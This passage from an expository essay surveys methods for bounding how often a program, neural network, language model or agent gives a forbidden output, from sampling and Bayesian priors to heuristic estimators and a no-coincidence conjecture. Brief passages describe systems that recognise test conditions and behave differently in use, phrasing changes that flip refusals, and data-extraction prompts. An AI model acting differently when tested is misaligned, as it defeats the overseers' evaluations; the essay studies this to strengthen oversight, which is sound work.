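Böhme proposes to skip the analysis of the code and just run the program many times. The number of runs depends only on the accuracy required. To estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a probability δ of a larger error, it is enough to make

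n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = δ = 0.001, this is 3.8 million runs, whether the program has ten lines or ten million.

Böhme compared this method with JPF-ProbSym, a tool for probabilistic symbolic execution, on two small programs that its developers had used to test it. Sampling took half a second on one program and about 5 seconds on the other, compared with 57 seconds and about seven minutes for JPF-ProbSym. Most of the sampled estimates were within 0.0005 of the exact probabilities. Böhme also found no reports of probabilistic symbolic execution on programs longer than a few hundred lines.

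Sampling did better in the comparison partly because an error of 0.001 was acceptable. One branch had a probability of 0.00012, about an eighth of that. For the valve program, 3.8 million runs would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, while symbolic execution finds all 15 bad inputs. Sampling is better for large programs and common events, but counting is better for rare failures in code simple enough to analyse.

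### A million clean runs

Suppose the overseer spends its whole budget on a million random runs of the 40-bit program and sees no forbidden output. If the failure rate is r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it in medical trials where no patient has had a side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand with warning in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

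Three in a million of 2^40 inputs is about 3.3 million, so the program could have that many bad inputs. This upper limit falls only in proportion to the number of runs. Netflix handled 86.4 billion requests a day in 2018, according to Böhme. If that many runs were all clean, the upper limit at 99% confidence would still be nearly 60 bad inputs.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 3 in a million, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It is not the overseer's credence that the bound holds.

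Böhme uses the same formula to check repairs. Suppose a program failed on 40 of a million random runs, and its developer says the fault is fixed. The 95% interval for the old failure rate starts at about 29 in a million, so the new version needs about 105,000 clean runs before the upper bound on its failure rate falls below that. Those runs would be good evidence that failures are rarer, but would not show that they have stopped.

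### How sure the overseer can be of "never"

The overseer needs a prior over K, the number of bad inputs, to turn a million clean runs into a credence that K is zero. The prior assigns a credence to each possible value of K before the test, and the result depends almost entirely on which prior the overseer chooses.

Suppose first that the overseer considers every K from 0 to N equally likely, where N = 2^40, and tests n = 1,000,000 different inputs. Imagine the N inputs and one marker in random order along a line, where every input to the left of the marker is bad. The marker is equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 positions, so every K is equally likely, as the prior requires. Now consider only the marker and the n tested inputs. The marker is equally likely to be in any of n + 1 positions among them, and the test is clean only if the marker comes first. The chance of a clean test is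 therefore 1/(n + 1). Since K = 0 guarantees a clean test and has a prior probability of 1/(N + 1), Bayes' rule gives

credence that K = 0 = [1/(N + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(N + 1),

or about one in 1.1 million. The posterior formula of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, gives the same answer.

Now suppose the overseer puts half its prior credence on K = 0 and spreads the other half evenly over the values from 1 to N. If K isn't zero, the chance of a clean test is still about one in a million. The credence that K = 0 is then

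0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.999999.

A third overseer might consider K = 0 and K = 1 equally likely and rule out every other value, which gives the 0.5000002 from earlier.

| Prior | Credence in "never" after a million clean runs | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every K equally likely | 0.0000009 | 1 × 10^-6 |
| Half on K = 0, half spread over all other values | 0.999999 | 1 × 10^-12 |
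| Half on K = 0, half on K = 1 | 0.5000002 | 4.5 × 10^-13 |

The second overseer is almost certain that the program never fails, but mainly because of its prior. A million runs are good at ruling out large values of K but poor at ruling out non-zero values below about 3.3 million. The second prior gave those small values a combined weight of only 0.00015%, so the overseer had nearly ruled them out before the test. But K is this small when a programmer hides one bad input or when a bug needs a rare coincidence.

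An overseer can avoid specifying its prior so precisely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses only the weights of a few ranges of failure rate and takes the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose the overseer gives 0.5 to a rate of zero, 0.1 to rates above zero but no higher than 1 in 100,000, and 0.4 to higher rates. A million clean runs almost eliminate the last group. In the least favourable case, the rates in the middle group are so close to zero that the test can't distinguish them from zero, and the credence in a rate of exactly zero is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. Another million clean runs would hardly change this figure. To raise it, the overseer needs evidence from outside the test, such as an analysis of the code, that justifies giving the middle group less weight.

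### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

The overseer can also prove some inputs safe and run the program only on the others. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that does this automatically. In the paper's example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, and only if a further condition holds that the solver can't analyse. About one input in 175 is that large. A single solver query proves that all the smaller inputs are safe, and DiSE then samples only from the large ones.

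A partial proof can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most one in a billion, sampling alone needs about 3 billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but a fraction w of the inputs, the overseer needs only w times as many runs, all on the remaining inputs. For w = 10^-6, that is about 3,000. Suppose the overseer of the 40-bit program can prove that the program is safe unless the first 21 bits are all 1s. That leaves 2^19, or 524,288, inputs, so the overseer can run them all and answer question A within its budget.

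Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on 126 programs from a public verification benchmark. It found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, and its median margin of error was 0.003. A purely symbolic method found the exact rate for 51, with a median margin of 0.043. Plain sampling had a smaller median margin, 0.0005, but it used Wilson's interval, which had missed the true value too often for very rare events in Böhme's simulations. The 126 programs were the manageable part of a set of 601. The tool's restrictions excluded 158 programs, and another 147 exceeded the time limit because of loops that didn't end.

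### Neural networks, language models and agents

Sampling works on a neural network as it does on any other program. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set a maximum failure rate and that developers use a sampling tool called RoMA to show their systems stay within it. They cite a test on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for exact counting. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes. Exact counting took hours, and on slightly larger networks it did not finish within a day.

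RoMA adds small random changes to an input, records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to these scores. It then uses the tail of the curve, rather than a count of failures, to calculate the probability of an error. RoMA can therefore report failure rates far smaller than counting could show with the same number of samples, but only if the scores follow a bell curve out to extremes that nobody has sampled. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always do so. The rule of three doesn't need this assumption, but it would take 3 billion runs to show the one-in-a-billion failure rates required in aviation.

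Other tools have too wide a margin of error to measure rare failures. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that needs only about 20,700 queries for 99.9% confidence, but its estimate may be off by 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a network that fails a third of the time from one that rarely fails, but not a failure rate of 1% from zero.

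A language model's words are usually sampled at random, so even a fixed prompt has a failure rate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to one prompt. They saw no harmful answers when the sampling was fairly predictable and four when it was more random. When no sample is harmful, the ordinary lower bound on the failure rate is zero.

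Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower bound by using the model's own probabilities. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word-piece, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a harmful answer consists of three pieces with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, its probability is 0.001, and the failure rate is at least that high. This is probabilistic symbolic execution with word choices as the branches. The tree of possible answers is too large to explore fully, so a heuristic steers the search towards harmful ones. If the heuristic is poor, the search finds fewer of them and the lower bound is weaker but still correct, provided the classifier that labels answers as harmful is right.

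*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds for each prompt in a random sample of 300. In a privacy test with prompts designed to extract data, it found with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of such prompts gave the model more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from the leaked Enron data.

For an agent that acts over many steps, what a clean test shows also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with several milestones that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent just before each milestone and record whether it gets past. Suppose the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. If any failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent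 has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

If the agent passes each of k milestones with a small probability p, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × p^k when a failure erases all progress, and (Bp)^k/k! when a failure erases none. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of finishing if failures erase all progress, but multiplies it by about sixteen if they erase none.

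### Looking at the results too often

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Suppose the overseer has to show that a program's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. It may approve the program after 3,000 runs with no failures, after 4,750 runs with at most one, or after 6,300 runs with at most two. Each rule on its own would wrongly approve the program about 5% of the time. But if the overseer checks at all three points and stops at the first good result, its chance of wrongly approving the program rises to 7.6% by the second check and 9.4% by the third. If it kept checking this way forever, it would be certain to approve the program eventually.

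Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, measured this effect in simulated comparisons of equally good game-playing agents. An evaluator who watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result declared a difference in 61% of cases. Böhme's algorithm has a milder form of the problem. It recomputes an ordinary interval as runs accumulate and stops once the interval is narrow enough, but the simulations that confirmed the interval's reliability used a fixed number of runs.

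A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every run, and with a probability of at least 95%, every one of these intervals contains the true value. The overseer can therefore look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. (Whether another run is worth its cost is a separate question.)

The usual construction relies on betting, much as logical induction does. A bettor starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, no matter when the bettor stops. So the chance that the bettor ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the bettor could stop at £20 and average more than £1. This result is Ville's inequality, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses it to let an auditor choose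 each test based on earlier results. The overseer can check the bettor's balance after every run and reject the claim if the balance ever reaches £20.

A bettor that stakes everything on a clean run each time reaches £20 after about 3,000 clean runs, which is the rule of three again. One failure leaves it with nothing, however, so this strategy is no use to an overseer that wants to continue after a failure. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas spread the bets over all possible values of K. Their 95% confidence sequence keeps every value for which

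(prior probability) / (probability after the test) < 20.

With an even prior and n clean runs, this ratio is 1/((n + 1)(1 − r)^n) for a failure rate of r, so the upper bound is about ln(20(n + 1))/n. After a million clean runs, the bound is 17 in a million instead of 3 in a million, which allows about 18 million bad inputs. It is higher because it stays valid through later failures and at any stopping point. The prior here is only a betting strategy, so a bad one widens the interval but doesn't affect the 95% guarantee, whereas the credence in "never" changed completely with the prior.

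*CELEUS* (2026) applies the same mathematics to language model evaluations, which can then stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

### The inputs and the program have to stay the same

All these bounds apply to inputs drawn from a stated distribution. If the inputs in real use follow a different distribution, the failure rate can rise by as much as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. Suppose the overseer has tested the 40-bit program on a million uniformly random inputs, but 1% of the inputs in use come from another source. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 3 in a million to about 1%. An attacker who chooses all the inputs and knows a single bad one can make the program fail every time.

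Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes in phrasing cause leading language models to switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, bound the risk over whole conversations, but they too have to specify how likely each conversation is. Böhme suggests sampling from real use, which gives the right distribution as long as users' habits stay the same. But the overseer then learns about a forbidden output only after the program has given it to somebody.

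An overseer can sometimes do without an input distribution when the randomness is inside the program. *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (Susag, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) treats the user's input as unknown and assigns probabilities only to the program's own random draws. In one example, a game show hides a car at random behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another with no car behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. The method shows that switching wins with probability 2/3 whichever door the contestant picked first. A result of this kind holds even if an attacker picks the input, but the random draws still need a known distribution.

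The program must also behave the same way in use as it did in the test. A program whose behaviour depends only on its 40-bit input will do so. If the program can also read a clock, remember earlier inputs or recognise signs of a test, it effectively has a 41st input bit. A million clean runs with that bit set to 0 provide no evidence about the 2^40 inputs on which it is 1.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the corresponding condition for agents the transport assumption and point out that their tests don't check it. The assumption is that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is no higher than in the tests. Matching averages aren't enough. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones in 1% of separate tests. If the attempts were independent, it would pass both on its first two attempts about once in 10,000 campaigns. But if some hidden condition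 holds in 1% of campaigns and makes every attempt succeed, the agent passes both once in 100 campaigns.

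## Estimating from a program's structure

When a program's failures are too rare to show up in a million runs, or it has too many paths to count, an overseer can still estimate its failure rate by working out how often each part behaves in a particular way and combining the results. But the estimate may be wrong if the parts are related in ways the overseer hasn't noticed.

Suppose the 40-bit program opens the valve only when three internal flags, A, B and C, are all up. The overseer runs the program a million times and finds each flag up in about one run in a thousand. It knows no reason for one flag to affect another, so it multiplies the three rates and estimates a failure rate of one in a billion. At that rate, about 1,100 of the 2^40 inputs would open the valve, and a million random runs would have a 99.9% chance of missing all of them.

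### Arguments in, best guess out

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the rule behind this multiplication the presumption of independence. If you have estimates of two quantities and know of no relation between them, you estimate their product by multiplying the estimates, and you revise the result if someone finds a relation. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical ways to understand neural networks.

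Number theorists often reason this way. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime, so x and x + 2 should both be prime about one time in eighty. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, partly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Without corrections, the same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of the two is always even.

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that would apply the rule and its corrections automatically. It takes a formal expression for some number Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns a best guess at Y, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). Christiano and colleagues compare it with a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". Neither program searches for arguments itself. But a heuristic estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments.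 It also has to accept several arguments at once because a new one may undermine an old one, whereas a single valid proof is enough to settle a statement.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With all twenty calculations, the estimate is exact.

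Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to meet six requirements:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y) for the same arguments.
- A proof that X is at least zero keeps the estimate of X from falling below zero, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
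- If no argument relates X to Y, then G(XY) = G(X)G(Y).

They knew of no estimator that met all six. For example, estimating a quantity as the midpoint of whatever range has been proved for it can give inconsistent results. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. Each of the products XY, X(1 − Y), (1 − X)Y and (1 − X)(1 − Y) is then 0 or 1, so the midpoint rule estimates each at 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the products add up to 1 because exactly one of them is 1.

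A valid argument can make an estimate worse. For example, if three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the error grows from 1 to 2. An adversary who chooses the arguments can usually exploit this, much as one who chooses the proofs can mislead a coherent reasoner.

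Logical induction doesn't fill this gap. Christiano and colleagues point out that it wouldn't identify a good heuristic argument from the argument alone, and would give weight to such arguments only after they had produced accurate predictions.

### A circuit, gate by gate

The rule is simple to try on logic circuits, where the task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random bits. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, in which two AND gates feed a third. (An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1.) Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives the estimates in the middle column.

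| Part of the circuit | Estimate | True probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| First gate: x₁ AND x₂ | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second gate: x₂ AND x₃ | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Output: first gate AND second gate | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 1/8 |

The last estimate is too low because x₂ feeds both of the first two gates. Once somebody points this out, the estimator can consider the two values of x₂ separately. If x₂ is 0, the output is 0. If x₂ is 1, the two gates copy x₁ and x₃, which are independent, so the output is 1 a quarter of the time. The corrected estimate is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

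A shared input can also make an estimate too high. In the circuit that Christiano and colleagues use, the last gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 with an estimated probability of 3/8, so assuming independence gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But the gates that supply those inputs share an input, so their outputs tend to agree, and the true probability is 16/64.

Splitting into cases takes a lot of computation when many gates share many inputs. Christiano and colleagues also describe an estimator that tracks only specified correlations and treats the rest as zero, but it often produces impossible answers. Suppose three events each have a probability of 1/3 and no two ever happen together. Assuming independence, the estimated probability that all three happen is 1/27. Each pair has a covariance of 0 − 1/9 = −1/9, so correcting for the three pairs adds 3 × 1/3 × (−1/9)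 = −3/27. The estimate is then −2/27, a negative probability. Each correction is right, but ignoring the three-way correlation makes them inconsistent with one another.

### When two flags exclude each other

Suppose someone traces the 40-bit program's code and finds that flag A can go up only if a certain checksum is even, and flag B only if the same checksum is odd. The flags can never both be up, so the program has no bad inputs.

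The second and third requirements would force a heuristic estimator to reach the same answer. If A, B and C each equal 1 when their flag is up and 0 when it is down, the failure rate is the average of ABC over all inputs. The checksum argument proves that the average of AB is zero, and the average of ABC is provably at least zero and at most the average of AB. Given these proofs, the estimator has to lower its estimate from one in a billion to zero.

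The overseer would not have learned this from the million runs. If A and B were unrelated, they would be up together in about one run in a million, so the overseer would still have a 37% chance of never seeing them together.

A different discovery could move the estimate in the other direction. If A and B always went up together because they tested the same thing, the failure rate would be one in a million, with about 1.1 million bad inputs. The consistency rules allow any rate from zero to one in a thousand. The presumption of independence gives one value in that range but doesn't narrow it.

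The overseer therefore has to be careful about question A, whether the program can fail at all. If it treats the 2^40 inputs as independent too, the chance that none of them is bad is about 10^-478, which makes it almost certain that the program can fail. One remark about a checksum reverses that conclusion. Christiano and colleagues make the same point with the equation a³ + b³ = c³. The presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that this equation has solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one. The presumption gave a better result for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation had no solutions, but the heuristic predicts rare ones, and a mathematician found some in 1988.

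The probabilities from such an argument cover only chance and rest on the assumption that nobody has missed a relation. The overseer has to supply its own credence in that assumption. If it assigns a 10% chance that some unnoticed rule keeps the valve shut, its credence that the program can fail should be about 90%. It could base the 10% on how often people had to revise such estimates for similar programs.

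### Errors that the estimator can't predict

The six requirements leave much unspecified, and two of them are informal. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar condition on their later prices.

The first formal version borrows the law of iterated expectations from probability theory. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a part of it. Then

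G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, an estimator that has seen only the digit of √101 puts the sum at 90.5. Its prediction of its own estimate after also seeing the digit of √102 should be 90.5 too, although that later estimate turns out to be 90.

A companion condition, error orthogonality, requires that

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition means that an estimate of some other quantity X, made with fewer arguments, shouldn't help predict that error. If it did, the estimate of Y should already have taken it into account.

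Because both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, a programmer could satisfy the first with a special case that recognises such questions and returns the required answer. Even the simplest instance contains the estimator's own code, so a designer can learn little from the conditions about what the estimator should output for an ordinary expression.

The paper therefore tries replacing the outer G with an average over a stated distribution of questions. An estimator is accurate with respect to X if

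average of (Y − G(Y | Π)) × X = 0.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, and its errors are uncorrelated with the estimate. But the errors are correlated with c₁, and adding 2c₁ makes the estimate exact. The errors of Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators are, in a similar sense, uncorrelated with every quantity an efficient program can compute.

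Trouble starts when an estimator has to combine arguments. Consider the expected product of several normally distributed variables with mean zero. For four variables, it is

s₁₂s₃₄ + s₁₃s₂₄ + s₁₄s₂₃,

where sᵢⱼ is the covariance of variables i and j, and there is one term for each way of pairing the variables off. For forty variables there are about 3 × 10^23 terms, though shortcuts exist for adding up some large groups of them. Suppose one argument supplies the first two of the four-variable terms and another supplies the last two. If the covariances are independent random numbers, the best combination gives each partial sum a weight of 2/3, because both include the middle term. With no overlap, the weights would be 1.

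In general, the right weights depend on how many terms the groups share. The paper proves that anyone who could always compute these weights efficiently could also solve 3SAT, an NP-complete problem. Approximate weights might be enough, but the obvious way to get them, by sampling terms, can take exponentially many samples.

A second test case shows that requiring accuracy can also lead to a wrong answer. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column, so for a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad + bc. It can be estimated simply from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. For 2 × 2 matrices with random normal entries, the most accurate weighted sum of these three estimates is 0.8 times the row and column estimates minus 0.4 times the grand-total estimate. For a matrix with a single 1 and three 0s,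 this gives −0.05, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate gives the correct answer, 0, but this method fails the accuracy condition.

The Alignment Research Center rejected accuracy as a definition for these reasons and left open which definition is right. It still endorses the requirements that estimates add up and respect proofs. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies both requirements for circuits. Some estimators satisfy both but still behave unreasonably.

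### Counting prime factors in two ways

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now prefer to call estimates of this kind "mechanistic", though they have no formal definition of the word. Their working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, for the whole program or any part of it.

By this rule, the estimate for the three flags was only partly mechanistic, because the overseer used sampling to measure how often each flag goes up. A fully mechanistic estimate would derive those rates from the code as well.

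The post's example concerns the numbers up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ over all these numbers.

Suppose you factor 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. The values of λ add up to 40. A sampling estimate divides by the 1,000 numbers checked and gives S = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so S starts at zero. The 1,000 known values then tell you nothing about the others, and you divide the same 40 by 2^30, which gives about 0.00000004. In terms of the share of numbers with an even count, the two estimates are 52% and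 50.000002%. (Each new value moves the mechanistic estimate of S by 1/2^30. The post gives half that, which is the change in the share.)

The mechanistic estimate is much better here if its assumptions are right. The total of 2^30 independent coin tosses, scored +1 and −1, is typically around 2^15 in size, so S should be roughly 0.00003 away from zero. An estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times as much. An estimate can use randomly chosen numbers and still be mechanistic, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

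If the presumptions were wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible. According to the post, the even split has a proof, and the independence of the values would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which has since become a theorem. Strictly, the hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the sum of λ up to N grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε) for any positive ε, which is roughly how fast the total of N coin tosses grows. The estimate of S relies on this part of the presumption. The theorem doesn't by itself show that the values at neighbouring numbers are unrelated, and it describes long-run growth, not the exact error at 2^30.

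The rule can look perverse when a program misbehaves. Suppose an argument from the code puts the failure rate at practically zero, but the overseer then runs the program on a hundred inputs and it fails on all of them. A sampling estimate would be close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^40, or about 9 × 10^-11, because nothing in the argument implies that the other inputs will fail. The Alignment Research Center accepts this consequence in a similar example, holding that if a program always gives the same output, there is a short explanation, and that the estimate should change only when someone supplies it. An overseer should block the program without waiting for the explanation, because the hundred failures show that something important is missing from the argument.

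The rule is more attractive when the runs show no failures. If a mechanistic estimate gives a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, a million clean runs barely change it, so good behavior on checked inputs does not lower the estimate for unchecked ones.

The Center hopes that mechanistic estimates can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, which it calls the matching sampling principle. One of its examples is a circuit with a 100-bit input that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because gates share inputs, an argument can include that fact. But the output might depend only on the first ten bits, with 49% of their 1,024 combinations happening to give a 1. The one-percentage-point difference then has no explanation, and is well within what chance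 would produce. The estimator can still use an argument to establish that the other ninety bits don't matter, then run all 1,024 cases. If it has enough computing power for only 512, it runs those and counts each of the rest as half a 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

### Whether every coincidence has a reason

All this assumes that there is an argument to find whenever the default estimate is badly wrong. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle of this kind, that any outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for instance, Gowers would expect somebody to be able to explain why, though the explanation might be a heuristic argument and not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from Gowers's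 proposal.

If the three-flag program never opened the valve, the default estimate would be wrong because of a coincidence with a probability of about 10^-478. The principle implies that something like the checksum must explain why the valve never opens.

The no-coincidence principle differs from induction. If 11% of the first million digits of pi were 3s, induction would predict that the pattern continues, whereas the principle predicts only that the pattern has a reason, which may or may not make it continue.

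The Center has turned a special case of the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. The circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n = 20, 2^40 inputs end in twenty zeros, which is also the number of possible inputs to the program with 40-bit inputs. So P resembles the claim that a program never gives a forbidden output.

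If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all 60-bit strings, each of those 2^40 inputs would have a chance of 2^-20, or about one in a million, of producing twenty final zeros. About a million of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

(1 − 2^-20)^(2^40) ≈ e^(−2^20) ≈ 10^-455,000.

Some circuits have property P for a visible reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns twenty final zeros into twenty final ones.

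The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that accepts every circuit with property P when given the right advice for that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice is a string whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.

If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and the Center's researchers reject. With 99%, the verifier only has to use the advice to recognise some structure that could give a circuit the property and that random circuits rarely have. It doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property.

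Acceptance therefore gives an overseer less assurance than it seems to. Suppose a circuit leaves its first 20 bits unchanged and scrambles the other 40 with no visible pattern. Only 2^20 cases then matter, each with a 2^-20 chance of producing the final zeros, so about 37% of such circuits have property P by luck. The verifier has to accept those, and it will presumably accept the other 63% too, because nothing tells them apart. A valve controller that passed such a test could still be more likely than not to open the valve on some input.

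### Evidence for and against the conjecture

Eric Neyman, who wrote the Center's post, reports that when researchers there randomly generated small circuits with property P, it was obvious from looking at each one why it had the property. This is encouraging, but the conjecture is about circuits of every size. The Center has also proved a similar principle for counting triangles in networks of points and lines, and others have extended it to polygons. The Center considers these cases too simple to settle much.

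Other results support the assumption that typical reversible circuits have little structure. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a random reversible circuit with L gates on n bits almost never has an equivalent with fewer than L/(n³ log n) gates, up to a constant factor. But this concerns the 99% of circuits that the verifier must reject, while the harder half of the conjecture is about the rare circuits that have property P.

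Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to a reply under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. One critic there argues that most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true", and that some theorems have only astronomically long proofs. The critic thinks mathematicians don't notice this because they study unusually well-behaved questions.

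Jacob Hilton replies for the Center that the principle covers only coincidences that are too unlikely for the number of cases considered. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so a property with a 1% chance should appear in about ten of them, and none of those needs a reason. With n = 20, property P has odds of one in 10^455,000, while the Center's recipe for a random circuit, which uses 400 layers of 20 gates, allows at most about 10^70,000 circuits. Chance alone shouldn't give even one of them the property. Hilton's reply answers the critic's examples of arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show that the reason for an extraordinary fact always fits in a short string.

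Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. They prove only that the remaining dependence shrinks polynomially as networks grow, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. They take no side on whether their conjecture is true.

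The printed version appears to need a repair. The property it treats as rare is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. Each input has a 2^-n chance of doing this, so a random network should have one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none and so have the property. No verifier can accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. The property would be rare enough if it were instead that no input makes even half the outputs negative.

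### What would refute it

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that, for every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given, there are circuits with property P that it accepts only with advice of more than polynomial length, or not at all. A single strange circuit would not be enough, because a verifier could have that circuit and its answer built in.

It may be impossible to exhibit a specific family of circuits that defeats every verifier. A commenter on the post points out that a proof that a whole family has property P has some fixed length, so a verifier could accept it as advice for every member. Neyman agrees for constructive proofs, but notes that someone might still show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit. The conjecture would also fail if property P turned out to be common among random circuits, since having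 P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Hilton says the Center would then have to abandon the conjecture.

The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work. If the conjecture is false, the Center says, it may stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Dunbar and Aaronson add that inscrutable circuits might then be common, and that people should expect to find them inside AI models.

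## Predicting neural network outputs from the weights

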